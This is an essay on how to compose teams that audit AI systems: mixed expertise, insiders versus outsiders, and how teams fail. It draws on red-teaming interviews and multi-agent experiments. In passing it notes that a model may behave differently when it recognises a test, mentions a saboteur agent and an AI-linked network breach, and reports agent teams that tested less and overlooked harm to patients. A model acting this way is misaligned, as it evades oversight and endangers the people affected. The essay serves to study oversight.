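The mixed team finds between five and six fewer code faults but about 18 more flaws of other kinds, most of them clinical errors. The company doesn't need to get the proportions exactly right. A team of four engineers, two security specialists, three clinicians and one patient would find 80 flaws. Having at least one person of each kind matters most. After nine engineers have finished, a tenth would find fewer than two new flaws, while a first clinician would find about seven.

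Several things could change the choice:

- If more than about 69% of the flaws were code faults, with the others in the same proportions as before, the ten engineers would find more than the mixed team. That might be true of an early prototype.
- If AI reviewers had already removed most of the code faults, the company could do with one or two engineers.
- If the auditors could see only outputs, the engineers would lose much of their advantage, because they couldn't read the code.
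- If a wrong dose counts for more than a dropped page, clinicians are worth more than the totals suggest.

Real engineers would also miss the same code faults more often than the calculation assumes, which should hurt the team of ten engineers more than the mixed team.

However, the example counts a flaw as found once somebody recognises it, which favours the mixed team. A clinician can report that the dose is wrong, but an engineer may need a day to find out why. With only three engineers, the company could have a long list of flaws that nobody has had time to explain. It might sensibly hire the clinicians and patients first, for a short time, and keep the engineers on afterwards.

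### More insiders or more outsiders

The ten auditors could be employees, outsiders or some of each. The main advantage of a larger internal team is that its members are there every day. They can watch a model while it trains and read the logs of agents that no customer will use. METR's investigators needed several visits to OpenAI to learn what the records meant, which an internal team would not. Both the July failures and the September network breach came to light because OpenAI was using or watching its own models, and an outside tester who arrived shortly before release would probably have missed both.

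Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses much the same reasoning to argue for outsiders. It says that tests of a finished model come too late, because serious risks can arise while a company is still using the model internally. These tests also leave out the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face. This seems right, since the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

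However, most of that is an argument for testing early, which insiders can already do. (Apollo also has an interest here, as one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.) The better argument for outsiders is that those who can publish have another way to be heard after somebody finds a flaw. Employees answer to managers who want to ship the product, and at OpenAI the leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

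The next hire should therefore depend on whether flaws are being missed or are being reported and then ignored. If nobody is reading the agents' logs, the company needs more staff, because six visitors can't read them all. If staff have already reported a problem and nothing happened, more staff may just produce more ignored reports, and the company would gain more from an outsider who can publish.

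### How a good mix fails

Even a well-chosen team may meet resistance within its own organisation. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Ren and colleagues trace several problems to resistance and inertia within organisations, including the marginalisation of vulnerable red teamers and some harms to vulnerable users that went unseen until after release. They recommend studying users and making red teaming part of the whole development process.

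The interviewees were 26 years old on average, and more than half had done the work for less than a year. Only two were women, and only one was a domain expert, in risk and crisis management. The researchers found them through social networks and personal introductions, so other red teams may be quite different. But if many teams are like this, few have someone who would recognise the wrong dose or who could easily tell a senior manager to delay a launch.

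The other two problems come from experiments with AI agents, so they apply most directly to teams of AI reviewers. In Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, groups of four language models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, they ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon, and in some versions only one agent had the expert reasoning behind the right answer. In others, different models answered hard exam questions. The researchers measured

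relative gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

On the exam questions, teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% lower than their best member did alone. If the best member got 80 of 100 questions right, the team would get about 75 with the smallest gap and about 47 with the largest.

The teams fell short even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. In an audit, a pharmacist agent might rate a flaw's severity as 9 out of 10, three engineering agents might rate it as 2, and the team might agree on 4. The tendency to compromise also meant that an agent instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

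Human groups seem to be better at deferring to experts. Pappu and colleagues cite older psychological studies in which groups that knew who their expert was deferred to that person and did about as well as the expert alone. Groups that didn't know usually only beat their average member. In those studies, a member could show the others that an answer was correct, but it isn't always possible to show that an output is harmful. For AI reviewers, it seems safer to collect each report separately and let an expert's objection stand until someone answers it.

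A team may also overlook a flaw because each member assumes that catching it is someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five of Anthropic's models. In the main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

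With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and only one to five points for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a team safer or less safe.

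The researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did notice. The table compares other arrangements with the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column gives the share of the improvement that these three behaviours statistically explain.

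| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent alone | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager shared with everyone, stated what the program had to achieve. It seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either.

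A higher score partly reflects a choice to spend more money, because a program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis. The agents were all Anthropic models, and they were building a system rather than auditing one. The researchers did not control whether agents tested or fixed things, so the last column doesn't prove that those behaviours caused the improvement. In the news task, the link between those behaviours and the gap was much weaker.

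John Darley and Bibb Latané showed in 1968 that people were slower to help in an emergency when they believed others were also present. Human auditors could plausibly leave problems to each other in the same way, but the experiments with a safety lead don't show how much having one would help human teams.

The problem could arise in the team of ten if the retrieval code drops the second page of the handbook entry, which has the warning about the enzyme deficiency. A clinician might see the wrong dose and assume that the model doesn't know enough medicine, while an engineer might notice the missing page but file it as a minor fault because she doesn't know what was on it. Somebody has to connect the two reports, and a lead with that job would need to see everyone's findings and run the whole system. The lead would also need the authority to delay the release, because the leads in the experiment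 had both responsibility for the flaws they found and the power to fix them.
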